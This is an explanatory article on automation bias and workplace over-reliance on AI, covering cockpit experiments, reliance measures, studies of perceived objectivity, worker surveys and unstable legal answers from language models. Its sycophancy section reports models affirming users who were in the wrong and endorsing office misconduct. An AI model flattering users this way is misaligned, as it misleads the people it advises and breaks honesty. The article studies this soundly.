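# Automation bias at work and the expectation that AI answers are objective

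## What automation bias is and how over-reliance is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. Psychologists described it in pilots in the 1990s, and researchers now study it wherever people work with software that proposes an answer. For example, a worker might check figures that an AI system has taken from company reports. The screen shows a table of greenhouse gas emissions. Above it is a line giving one of the figures for 2020 as 533, "according to the AI", with the question "Is this correct?" Clicking "Correct" finishes the item, but after clicking "Incorrect" the worker may have to find the right number and type it in. Although the screen shows everything needed to check the figure, agreeing with the AI is the quickest way to finish.

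Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed that screen to 2,784 people in *Bias in the Loop*. Their experiment follows some thirty years of research that began in aviation, and it uses terms from that research that are easily confused. Automation bias is a way of working, and it may do no harm on a given day because the system may be right. Over-reliance is the harmful outcome, in which a person follows the AI's output when it is wrong and would have done better without it. Under-reliance is the opposite failure, where a person rejects or ignores correct output that would have fixed an error.

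### Cockpit experiments

*Automation Bias*, a study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues of pilots flying with computerised cockpit displays, uses the term for the errors people make when they treat a machine's prompts as a mental shortcut, or "heuristic replacement", instead of looking closely and thinking the matter through. In the cockpit, pilots rely on the computer's message instead of checking the instruments.

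Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because of a false warning, even though the engine's gauges read normal. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a payroll officer lets a duplicate payment through because the software raised no alert.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on five studies, counts both kinds of error in a simple flight simulation. Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they also watched gauges and a map. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid stayed silent on six that needed a response and gave a wrong instruction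 on six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without an aid missed 0.18 of the same six. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was always visible, and almost a quarter of them followed all six.

These students underestimated the aid's reliability, estimating it at about 82% on average when it was 94%, both in announcing events and in giving correct instructions. A low opinion of a system's accuracy therefore does not guarantee that a person will check it, so surveys of trust are a poor guide to what people do when they use the system.

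Most later work cites the account in Parasuraman and Manzey's (2010) review of the experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. Researchers had treated automation bias separately from complacency, which is the poor monitoring of an automated system by the person in charge of it. Parasuraman and Manzey explained both by how people allocate attention. A person with several things to do at once tends to take attention away from the task that a machine already covers, and then looks at the raw information less often, or looks without taking it in. This fits a finding from the cockpit study by Mosier and colleagues, whose pilots tended to "remember" confirming cues that had never been there, so people who have not checked may sincerely believe that they have.

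Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in novices and experts, in individuals and teams, and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it. One of Skitka's experiments, with 144 students working alone or in pairs, suggests that training can reduce some errors. Neither working in pairs nor a display prompt to verify each instruction changed the number of errors. But students who had heard an explanation of commission and omission errors beforehand made an average of 2.59 commission errors out of a possible six, compared with 3.84 after the ordinary training. Their omission errors did not fall. A plausible reason is that a warning about bad advice helps only when the system gives advice, whereas omission errors occur when it gives none.

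### Why people stop checking

Workload is the longest-documented cause of over-reliance. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, and AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that time pressure and high workload can lead to automation bias in clinics. The agency also points out that when hospitals buy AI tools to reduce workload, clinicians who carefully review every output save little time, so the benefit depends on checking less.

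Accountability matters too, but apparently an employer can't simply impose it. Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would have to answer for their performance, and this had no significant effect. In a later analysis of the same data, pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to err. Similarly, students in Skitka's study who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors. These last two results are correlations. Careful people may both feel more responsible and check more, in which case making careless people feel more responsible would not make them careful.

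Beck and colleagues ran an experiment that mainly examined the effort of checking and people's attitudes to AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cite it in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on the risks of general-purpose AI. Online crowdworkers in the United States each checked ten emissions tables. The researchers presented the suggested figures as the AI's but chose them by hand to control where the errors fell. They randomly varied whether workers who rejected a figure also had to enter the correct one, whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong, and whether the most accurate tenth of workers would earn a bonus of 75 pence. They then scored the last seven tables, four of which contained a wrong suggestion.

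Having to type in a correction changed the kind of mistakes people made but had little effect on the number. Those who had to type one in rejected fewer suggestions and let more wrong ones through, which on its own would suggest that the extra effort increased automation bias. But they also changed fewer correct figures to wrong ones, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. That difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes and time spent.

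Neither the bonus nor the quality of the first three suggestions had a meaningful effect, but attitudes to AI did. Among the 1,230 workers who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, those who viewed it favourably missed more errors. Sceptics rejected more suggestions, including good ones, but were still more accurate overall. Their advantage was partly due to the study's design, because more than half of the scored suggestions were wrong. If the system were wrong only one time in twenty, needless rejections would affect accuracy far more, and the sceptics might well be the less accurate group.

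Detection also depended on the type of error. Workers caught 82% of errors with wrong digits and about 77% of those with a figure from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the accounting rules. Not all of these misses can be attributed to deference, because a worker who does not know the rule cannot find the mistake by looking harder. Nobody in the experiment did the task without suggestions, so there is no way to tell how many of the mistakes workers would have made unaided.

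Crowdworkers may also not represent professionals well. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared experiments on AI systems that explain their recommendations. Three of the studies that reported automation bias gave specialists a task from their own work, and these found much weaker evidence of it than the others. All four studies that reported no automation bias also used specialists on suitable tasks. The survey attributes this to people having little reason to review a result properly when they have no stake in it. The failure of the bonus in the emissions experiment does not refute this, because a small chance of 75 pence is a much weaker incentive than a professional's liability and reputation. But the cockpit findings show that experts are not immune. The size of the bias among experts doing their own jobs is still less certain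 than the number of experiments suggests. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) counted 22 studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used novices.

### Measuring reliance case by case

How often people agree with an AI is close to useless on its own as a measure of over-reliance. A doctor and a diagnostic system may agree because both are right, because both are wrong, or because the doctor gave in, and a high rate of agreement looks the same in all three cases. Raees and Papangelis also distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behavior. An employee may distrust a system and still have to use it.

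To show over-reliance, a researcher needs to know what the person would have answered alone. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore starts from the person's own prediction, made before any contact with the AI's recommendation. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, turned the same sequence of first answer, advice and final answer into two measures, whose formulas *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases in which the AI could have helped:

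RAIR = cases in which the person switched to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI right

Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the cases in which the AI could have done damage:

RSR = cases in which the person kept the right answer ÷ all cases in which the person was first right and the AI wrong

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives 1 as the ideal score on each. A person who scores 1 on both accepts every useful correction and rejects every harmful one.

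In a hypothetical example of how the measures work, a professional decides 100 cases alone and gets 70 right. An AI system then answers each case, and the professional can change the original decision.

| | Professional first right (70 cases) | Professional first wrong (30 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 60 cases: both agree, nothing changes | 20 cases: switches on 13, so RAIR = 13/20 = 65% |
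| AI wrong | 10 cases: holds firm on 6, so RSR = 6/10 = 60% | 10 cases: stays wrong |

If nothing else changes, the professional gains 13 right answers and loses 4, and accuracy rises from 70% to 79%. The system improves accuracy overall, but that figure doesn't show the four cases in which the professional had the right answer and gave it up. If the professional had judged the advice perfectly, the total would have been 90. Over-reliance accounts for 4 of the 11 cases that separate 79 from 90, and under-reliance accounts for the other 7.

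A more stubborn colleague who switches on only 9 of the 20 useful corrections but never abandons a right answer also ends at 79%, with an RAIR of 45% and an RSR of 100%. The average therefore doesn't show that this professional needs help resisting bad advice, while the colleague needs help accepting good advice. It also counts every error equally, although four lost answers may matter more than thirteen gained ones if they concern a patient's cancer or a client's deadline.

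Skitka's flight simulation shows how overall accuracy can hide over-reliance. Students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. The aided students gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events for which the aid gave correct prompts, but about six fewer on the twelve for which it was silent or wrong. Researchers have to count those twelve events separately to detect the over-reliance.

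Accepting advice is not in itself a bias. The AI in the invented example is right on 80 of the 100 cases, so a professional who accepted every answer unread would score 80%, one percentage point more than the professional who weighed each answer. Accepting everything is sensible for someone who cannot tell the system's good answers from its bad ones, even though it means getting wrong the ten cases where the professional alone would have been right and the AI is not. It becomes a problem when people have the skill and time to check whether an answer is right but rely on the system instead.

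People also make mistakes by rejecting a machine's correct advice, so not every error made with a machine should be assumed to come from deference. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with members of the public on an identification task, in which participants made a first judgement and then received advice that could contradict it. Both groups discounted correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The experiment tested only commission errors, so it did not measure how often either group would miss something that the system failed to flag.

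RAIR and RSR record what people did but not why, so reasoned reliance and blind compliance can produce the same score. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) makes this objection to outcome measures in general. Asking people for a first answer also makes them think before they see the advice. Many would not do this at work, so the scores may overstate how independent they are. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that most experiments used systems that predict a single label, which a person can accept or reject. Reliance on a longer answer, such as a memorandum, is harder to measure because the reader may reject its conclusion but still believe one of its false premises.

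### Four meanings of an objective answer

How much deference an adviser deserves depends on the adviser's qualities. People often defer to a machine because they consider it objective, but "objective" covers four properties, and a machine can have some of them without the others.

Accuracy means the answer agrees with the facts. For example, a system asked for the notice period in a supplier's contract gives the ninety days the contract specifies. Consistency means the same question gets the same answer each time, however it is worded, so two colleagues who ask about the hotel allowance on different days get the same limit. Independence from the user means the answer does not shift toward what the user believes or wants to hear, so a manager who says she likes a budget gets the same list of faults as one who gives no opinion. Impartiality means the answer does not favour one person or group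 without good reason, so two applicants with the same record get the same score, whatever their names.

A payroll program that uses last year's tax rate is consistent and unaffected by anyone's wishes, but its results are wrong every month. A screening tool can be accurate for most applicants and still concentrate its errors on one group. People who find that a system is consistent, impartial, accurate overall or fair across groups have learned little about whether it has the other qualities, yet calling it "objective" encourages them to assume it has them all.

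Older office software made the assumption fairly safe for two of the four, consistency and independence from the user, because a calculator returns the same total whatever the user hopes to see. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots like ChatGPT, is trained on text and writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word or word fragment. Neither property is automatic in these models, because the choice of words can vary from one run to the next and training partly rewards answers that users approve of.

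The way language models present their answers makes these failures harder to notice. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, notes that language models differ from earlier automated advisers in giving a fluent explanation with their advice, which makes it more credible to the reader. They also use the same tone whether the subject is tax, medicine or personnel, which Okumura identifies as a second difference. Participants in Skitka's simulation could check the monitoring aid against a gauge, but a user who asks a language model about an unfamiliar field often has no such check and is left to judge the answer by the quality of its prose.

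## Experiments on whether people think AI advice is objective

People who cannot check an AI system's answer can judge it by its source, and many believe that a machine has no interests of its own. Researchers have tested this belief by letting people choose whether a human or a computer should assess them, by changing the label on a piece of advice, and by asking how objective an adviser seemed. These experiments study perceived objectivity, which is how objective people think an adviser is, whether or not they are right. The results are mixed. Many people expect a computer to be fairer than a boss they distrust, yet most would rather have a human assess them. Advice can also change people's minds even when they have a low opinion of the machine that gave it.

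### Where the expectation comes from

S. Shyam Sundar, a communication researcher at Pennsylvania State University, gave the belief its usual name, the machine heuristic. It is the mental shortcut of assuming that machines are more accurate, consistent and unbiased than people. For example, an employee who hears that software drew up the holiday rota may assume that friendships didn't affect it and not check who got which weeks. In 2024 Sundar and a colleague published a questionnaire that measures how strongly people hold the belief, so researchers no longer have to infer it from how people treat computers.

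The idea behind the shortcut is older than computers. The historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison described a scientific ideal of "mechanical objectivity", in which a photograph or an X-ray shows nature more faithfully than a person can because the apparatus has no values or personal interests. Pethig and Kroenung (2022), in *Biased Humans, (Un)Biased Algorithms?*, use this ideal to explain why people trust algorithms they cannot inspect. They add that scholars stopped treating photographs as plain reality long ago, but that the idea still appeals to intuition.

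Offices and courts have their own version of objectivity, called mechanical objectivity. Schenk (2025), in *Heartless Rulez! Mechanical objectivity, empathic understanding, and the permissibility of AI*, describes it as producing outcomes by standard rules, without personal judgement or discretion. A clerk who applies the published mileage rate to every claim is objective in this sense. So is a traffic warden who fines a driver for returning three minutes late, even though the driver was helping a friend find her keys.

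Schenk distinguishes this kind of objectivity from reliability and freedom from bias, because a rule can apply to everyone in the same way and still be wrong or unfair. Pethig and Kroenung give the example of an algorithm for estimating job seekers' chances of finding work, which Austria's public employment service published in 2018. It consistently gave women lower chances than men with the same characteristics.

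Ordinary office software strengthens the expectation that AI answers are objective. Spreadsheets and databases give everyone the same answer, so people who have used them for years reasonably expect the same of a language model. But language models work differently, and de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026) note in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* that even identical prompts can produce different results.

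Despite the machine heuristic, people often prefer to rely on a human. In a review of 17 studies, Pethig and Kroenung found this preference regularly, and psychologists call it algorithm aversion. It was stronger among experts than laypeople, after people had seen the algorithm fail, and when the task seemed subjective or moral. The two exceptions were laypeople, who relied on algorithms for numerical tasks with a definite answer, and investors, who followed an algorithm's advice more than a crowd's.

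In a survey experiment by Schenk, 793 students in Switzerland judged whether it would be permissible to let an AI system decide criminal court cases. Both mechanical objectivity and the capacity to understand other people's feelings and motives affected their judgements. Students with a strong need for contact and solidarity with others gave more weight to the AI's lack of empathy. Apparently people can accept that a machine follows rules impartially and still think it should not decide such cases.

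### Choosing a computer over a biased boss

Pethig and Kroenung expected women to prefer an algorithm when they feared that a man would be prejudiced against them. They tested this in three studies with 1,107 people in the United States, including 528 women.

In the first study, unemployed people looking for work could earn 50 cents if an evaluator rated them more likely than another participant to find a job within six months. They chose an algorithm or a research assistant as the evaluator, and the researchers randomly varied the assistant's sex. Among the 76 women, 66% chose the algorithm when the alternative was a man, but only 39% did when it was a woman. Most of the 42 men chose the algorithm in either case. The researchers then paid everyone the bonus without evaluating anybody.

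In the second study, people imagined applying for their dream job. Of the 164 women, 46% chose the algorithm over a man and 25% chose it over a woman. The original sample had only 119 usable answers from women, and the gap among them (44% against 31%) could have been due to chance. The researchers then recruited another 200 people and found a clear difference. They report this openly, but collecting more data after an inconclusive result makes a false positive more likely.

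The third study tested whether perceived objectivity was the reason. The participants, 288 women and 311 men, imagined applying for a post in a new unit of their own company and indicated on a seven-point scale whether they wanted an algorithm or a human resources manager to assess them. Women leaned further toward the algorithm when the manager was a man (3.52) than when the manager was a woman (3.02), a difference that only just reached statistical significance. They then rated, on an eleven-point scale, how logical and objective they expected each assessor to be. On average they rated the algorithm 0.60 points above a male manager and 0.27 points below a female one.

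That pattern fits the theory, but the evidence for it is weak. The difference between the two ratings was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.061), and the researchers could show that perceived objectivity explained the women's preference only by using a 94% confidence interval instead of the standard 95%. Women who saw the algorithm as more objective did prefer it more strongly, but they rated its objectivity after stating their preference, so some may have been justifying a choice they had already made.

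The choices are also harder to interpret because participants in the second and third studies were told to pick whichever assessor would give them the best chance of success. A woman who chose a female manager may have hoped for sympathy instead of neutrality, and a woman who chose the algorithm may only have thought it less hostile. Participants overall did not prefer algorithms. Only 33% of all participants in the second study chose the algorithm, and the average answer in the third was 3.03, on the human side of the midpoint.

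According to the University of New Hampshire's *UNH research finds employees perceive computers as more trustworthy* (2025), accounting researcher Yunshil Cha found a similar reversal in performance reviews. Cha asked 120 people to imagine that either a supervisor or an AI system would review their work using the same criteria. Some learned that the supervisor had earlier recommended them for promotion over their teammates. Others learned that the supervisor had recommended the teammates but ended up with the participants anyway.

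| What the supervisor had done before | Trust in the AI's review (out of 7) | Trust in the supervisor's review (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended the teammates | 4.66 | 2.71 |
| Recommended the participant | 4.43 | 5.08 |

Trust in the AI was almost the same in both situations, while trust in the supervisor changed by more than two points. Cha attributes the preference for AI to its perceived objectivity. This may be right, but the results would be the same if people felt lukewarm about the AI but strongly distrusted the supervisor. People also trusted the supervisor more than the AI when they expected the bias to help them, so employees who want an objective review when they fear a bad one may accept a review biased in their favor.

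The University of Kansas' *Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows* describes a hiring experiment by Rebecca Baumler and Cameron Piercy. Nearly 250 people went through an online job application and learned whether they had got a role they wanted. The decision came from a hiring manager, an algorithm, or a manager using an algorithm. Who or what decided made no apparent difference to how fair people thought the decision was.

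Baumler and Piercy also told some applicants that the decision-maker had made 1,000 hiring decisions and was known to be unbiased. The claim helped when the decision-maker was a manager, with or without an algorithm. When it was an algorithm alone, applicants who heard the claim gave lower fairness ratings than those who did not. Giving people a reason for the decision, such as a qualification they lacked and others had, also helped.

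If applicants simply assumed that machines were unbiased, the assurance should have done no harm. Piercy suggests that it made people think about what a machine cannot understand, such as what an internship was worth to them. The Kansas applicants also had no particular reason to suspect the manager, whereas Cha's participants had learned of a specific grievance and the women in the other studies could see that the alternative was a man. People seem to see a machine as objective mainly when they compare it with a human they think is biased. This would explain all three results, although no single experiment has tested it.

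### Flattering advice that people rated as objective

In these studies, the participants were the people being assessed. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice is in a different position, because the chatbot has only that person's side and may tend to agree with it. The tendency to agree with, flatter or affirm users without good reason is called sycophancy, and it comes partly from training on users' approval.

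Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how common sycophantic AI advice was and then tested how people respond to it. On average, eleven language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. The test material included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum members had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases. Companies have since replaced many of these models, so the figures are for an earlier generation.

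The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the forum and read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or told them they were at fault. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI system set up to be either sycophantic or not. Afterwards they rated, on seven-point scales, how much they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

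| Experiment | What varied besides the sycophancy | Change in feeling "in the right" | Change in willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a (804 people, imagined quarrel) | Warm or machine-like style | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| 2b (801 people, imagined quarrel) | Reply labelled as human or as AI | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| 3 (800 people, own conflict, live chat) | Nothing else | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

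The changes are differences between people who received sycophantic advice and people who received critical advice. There was no neutral group, because readers tended to take a neutral reply as mild approval. The table therefore doesn't separate the effect of flattery making people more sure of themselves from the effect of criticism making them less sure. The effects were also smallest in the most realistic experiment. According to the first version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), the team deliberately asked for ambiguous and fairly minor conflicts, about which people might still change their minds. The effect on a bitter dispute could be different.

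Participants rated sycophantic and non-sycophantic AI as equally objective, according to Stanford's account of the study, *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*. They did not seem to notice that the sycophantic advice was one-sided. Cheng and colleagues also found that people often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest" when the models were only echoing them.

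Wording may be one reason. According to Stanford, the models seldom told users outright that they were right, and instead expressed approval in neutral, academic language. One user had pretended to be unemployed for two years in front of a girlfriend and asked whether this was wrong. The model called it "unconventional" and attributed it to a genuine wish to understand the relationship apart from money.

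Another reason is that each participant saw only the reply to their own side. People can tell from one answer whether its tone is even, but they have to compare answers given to different users to tell whether the judgement depends on who is asking. The girlfriend might have received an equally measured paragraph supporting her.

In Experiment 2b, Cheng and colleagues measured how objective each participant thought the adviser was, and sycophancy had a larger effect on those who gave higher ratings. In their regressions, for each unit of perceived objectivity, sycophancy reduced willingness to make amends by a further 0.52 (q < 0.01) and raised the feeling of being in the right by a further 0.72 (q < 0.05), where q is a significance level adjusted for the number of outcomes tested. The average effects in the same experiment were −1.04 and 1.55.

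On this reading, believing that an adviser is objective makes flattery more effective, since praise from a neutral party is more persuasive than praise from a friend. But the researchers measured this belief rather than assigning it at random, so being convinced by a reply may instead lead people to call the adviser objective. This could happen whether a flattering reply convinces them that they are more in the right or a critical reply convinces them that they are less so. These reactions would produce the same coefficients even if perceived objectivity had no effect of its own. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving some people a reason to doubt the adviser's neutrality before they read the reply.

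The labels in experiment 2b raise another problem for the machine heuristic. The AI had written every reply, but half the participants believed that a person had. They trusted the adviser more than the other half did, by 0.56 points for competence and 1.09 for integrity, rated the advice as better, and were more willing to return. Yet the label had no significant effect on how much the advice persuaded participants, although an experiment of this size could have missed a modest difference.

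People's preference for human advice about a quarrel with a friend is not surprising, and the heuristic might well be stronger for a question about tax. The results for the labels do show that low trust offered little protection. The students in Skitka's flight simulation similarly underestimated their monitoring aid but still followed its wrong instructions. In experiment 2a, a warm or machine-like style also made no difference to people's judgements, so a company should not expect its chatbot to mislead people less if it has a dry, impersonal tone.

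Some of this applies to work. An employee who asks a chatbot about a dispute with a colleague is in nearly the same situation as the participants, because the model gets only one side and the colleague is not there to correct it. A manager who asks for comments on her own reorganisation plan also has some self-regard at stake and usually reads only one answer. The first part of the research used 6,560 statements about harmful actions, including office misconduct such as putting a former supervisor's signature on a piece of work and lying about having sent some documents. Across the whole set, the models endorsed the action in 47% of the replies that took a clear position.

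Other parts of the findings are harder to apply to professional work. Whether someone owes a friend an apology is a matter of judgement, but an accountant can look up a tax rate and a lawyer can read the case that a chatbot cites. Professionals may also be less attached to an answer about a client than to an account of their own behaviour, and they can lose their licence for a mistake. The experiments measured feelings and intentions, and they compared groups instead of following each person from a first answer to a final one. They therefore give no RAIR or RSR, and they cannot show how often a professional would give up a correct judgement for a wrong one. The evidence that people mistake agreement for neutrality is good, but measuring how much error this causes at work requires studies of people doing their own jobs.

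### Surveys of workers' trust in AI

Surveys cover far more workers than the experiments do, and their headlines contradict each other. In August 2026 Charter, a workplace research and media company, surveyed 5,002 US office workers who use AI in their jobs. Peck (2026), in *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves*, reports that 32.8% of the executives and 34.8% of the managers said they trust AI more than their own judgement, compared with only 16.3% of individual contributors, the employees who manage nobody.

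The sample included 503 executives, so the small difference between them and the managers is probably noise, but the gap between both groups and other staff is too large to be due to chance. Brian Elliott, who co-wrote the Charter report, thinks executives mostly need summaries and general answers, which AI does well, while their staff work on details where its weaknesses are easier to see. He also points to the pressure on leaders to have an answer quickly. If he is right about how their work differs, executives trust AI more partly because they seldom see it fail.

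In a June 2026 survey, by contrast, 97% of workers relied on human judgement before turning to AI. Human Resources Director's *No AI takeover* (2026) reports that 74% of the 1,006 employed Americans surveyed started with their own judgement, 23% with a colleague or manager, and 3% with AI. The survey came from Resume Now, which O'Bannon's *Workplace Trust in AI* (2026) identifies as an AI résumé builder. A company that sells AI to job seekers has some interest in reporting that workers use it sensibly.

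The two surveys conflict less than their headlines suggest, because they asked different questions of different people. Charter interviewed only AI users and asked whom they trust more. Resume Now also included people who had not been using AI at work a year earlier, and asked where they turn first. Someone who thinks about a decision, then asks a chatbot and does whatever it recommends, could still belong to the 97%. When Resume Now asked what people would do if an AI and a coworker disagreed, 28% said they would follow the AI. Across Charter's three groups, weighted by size, about 24% trust AI over themselves. On these more comparable questions, about a quarter of respondents in each survey favoured the AI.

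Many of the other figures in circulation come from companies that sell AI:

- Glean, a vendor of workplace AI, reports that 44% of "high AI achievers" consider AI fairer than their boss. This is the closest any of the surveys comes to a question about impartiality, but it covers only a group that the company singled out as successful users.
- The software company SAP found in 2025 that 74% of executives trusted AI more than colleagues or friends for business advice, according to Batchelder (2026), in *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much*.
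- WalkMe, which sells AI software to businesses, surveyed 2,037 US workers and found 90% of them confident in using AI, as Fortune (2026) reports. In another WalkMe survey, 54% of employees had bypassed their company's AI tools and done a task by hand in the previous 30 days, according to Dallas Express' *Executives Love AI, Workers Don’t* (2026).

Futurism describes a smaller poll in which the market research agency 3Gem found that 140 of 200 British business leaders had second-guessed their own ideas when these conflicted with an AI's recommendation. This could be automation bias, or a sensible response to a good recommendation. Similarly, the employees who bypassed their company's tools may have ignored correct advice, which would be under-reliance, or avoided a tool that did the job badly.

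Younger workers seem wary of AI. Batchelder cites a survey of 1,572 Americans aged 14 to 29 by Gallup, the Walton Family Foundation and the investment firm GSV Ventures. Among those with jobs, 69% said they trust work done without AI more than AI-assisted work, and 3% most trusted work done entirely by AI. Even so, about half of all respondents used AI at least once a week.

None of these surveys observed anyone relying on AI. Peck makes this point about Charter's survey, which recorded what executives think of AI but not whether they follow it in important decisions. Respondents who say they trust AI more than their own judgement are not judging a specific answer, and may be thinking of a spelling check or a merger. Their response also cannot show over-reliance, because trusting AI is reasonable wherever it is the better judge. People who distrust AI can still be influenced by it, like the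 participants who doubted its advice but were persuaded by it.

In Charter's figures, according to Batchelder, 81% of executives said they always or usually fact-check AI output before using it, compared with 71% of workers. But executives were 3.3 times as likely as workers to use outputs they doubted. Elliott suspects that executives are less afraid of losing their jobs over a mistake. They may also check less than they believe, like the pilots who "remembered" cues that had never appeared on their instruments.

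The academic survey of software practitioners by de Souza Santos and colleagues gives a more detailed account from a single profession. The 119 respondents described language models as a routine part of their work. Many answers suggested over-reliance, because people turned to the model before reading the documentation or asking a colleague, but they also said they still verified its output. The study was designed to collect experiences, not to estimate how common they are. It also relied on respondents' own reports of how well they checked, and they could truthfully describe either skimming the code or testing it line by line as verification.

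## Lawyers who received unstable answers and invented cases

Lawyers leave a better record of how they use AI than most professionals do, because they file much of their work in court, where opponents have good reason to check it. Since 2023, judges in many countries have found citations to decisions that don't exist, often because someone copied them from a chatbot without looking them up. Researchers have also found a less visible problem. When they ask one model the same legal question many times, its answer about which party should win sometimes changes. Both problems come from the way language models generate text.

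### How a language model chooses its words

Suppose a lawyer describes a contract dispute and asks a model whether the buyer or the seller should win. The model writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it takes all the text so far, including the lawyer's question, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how well it would fit next. A formula called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one:

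pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

sᵢ is the score of token i, pᵢ is its probability, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. T is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. The software then draws one token at random according to the probabilities, a step called sampling. It adds the token to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

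Suppose a model is about to name the winner, and at a temperature of 1 it has a 0.6 probability of writing "buyer" and a 0.4 probability of writing "seller". Two lawyers who ask independently will get different answers 48% of the time, because there is a 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 chance that the first gets "buyer" and the second "seller", and the same chance of the reverse. Each lawyer sees only one recommendation, with no sign that the model could easily have named the other party.

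Lowering the temperature to 0.5 doubles the gap between the scores, which has the same effect as squaring the two probabilities, to 0.36 and 0.16, and rescaling them to add up to one. "Buyer" then has a probability of about 0.69 and "seller" 0.31, and the two lawyers still disagree about 43% of the time. At a temperature of 0.1, "buyer" comes up 98% of the time and they disagree only about 3% of the time. The formula is undefined at zero, so in practice a temperature of 0 means always taking the token with the highest score.

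A low temperature makes answers more consistent but not more accurate. If the seller should win, the model in this example is wrong 60% of the time at a temperature of 1 and every time at 0. The figure of 0.6 is the probability that the word "buyer" comes next in the text, not the chance that a court would find for the buyer.

In a longer answer, the verdict often depends on words the model wrote well before it. If the model happens to write early on that the delivery date was essential to the contract, later sentences tend to build on that point, and one verdict may be almost certain by the time the model names a winner. A different phrase in the second paragraph could have led to an equally fluent argument for the other side.

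Real services can give different answers even at a temperature of 0. The leading models are proprietary, so outsiders cannot say exactly why, but Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, suggest some likely causes. One is rounding, which makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps only four digits. If it adds 0.4 to 1,000 three times, it rounds back to 1,000 each time. If it adds the three 0.4s together first, it gets 1.2, and the total rounds to 1,001.

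Cloud services also spread requests over many machines with different hardware and workloads, so the order of the additions can change from one request to the next. This rarely matters, but when two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny rounding difference can decide which ranks first, and the rest of the answer may change.

### Asking the same legal question many times

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme measured how often this affects the verdict. They took 500 decisions of the US federal courts of appeals in which one judge had dissented, since a split panel suggests a hard question. A model summarised each case in five paragraphs, giving the facts and then the best arguments for each side, and replaced the names so that other models would not recognise it. They put every question to each of three models 20 times in identical words, with the temperature at 0 and the other settings chosen to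 reduce variation. They counted a model as unstable on a question if any of its 20 verdicts differed.

| Model | Temperature | Questions on which the verdict varied |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 0 | 53 of 500 (10.6%) |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 215 of 500 (43.0%) |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0 | 252 of 500 (50.4%) |
| o1 | 1 | 14 of 50 (28%) |

OpenAI's o1, an early model that reasons at length before answering, did not allow a temperature of 0, and its cost limited the test to 50 questions. Its answers still seemed more stable than GPT-4o's.

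Two lawyers would get conflicting advice less often than the percentages suggest. A question counts as unstable even if a model names the buyer 19 times out of 20, but two lawyers who each ask it once will get different answers only about 10% of the time. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 gave nearly unanimous answers like this to many questions.

A legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions, and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed in how they weighed the arguments. In one free speech case, the outcome depended on whether a restriction on advertising went further than necessary, and the models' answers to that question varied between runs. Experienced judges had disagreed about these cases too, so some variation is understandable. An accurate answer would have been that the case could go either way, but the test required the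 models to pick a winner, and anyone who asked only once could not have seen how close the choice was.

Asking a second model is a weak check on the first. Any two of the three main models agreed in 70% to 79% of cases, but each matched the court's decision in only 46% to 54%. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that the summaries may have favored one side in some questions, or that similar training leads the models to similar answers. In either case, a lawyer could mistake the models' agreement for independent confirmation.

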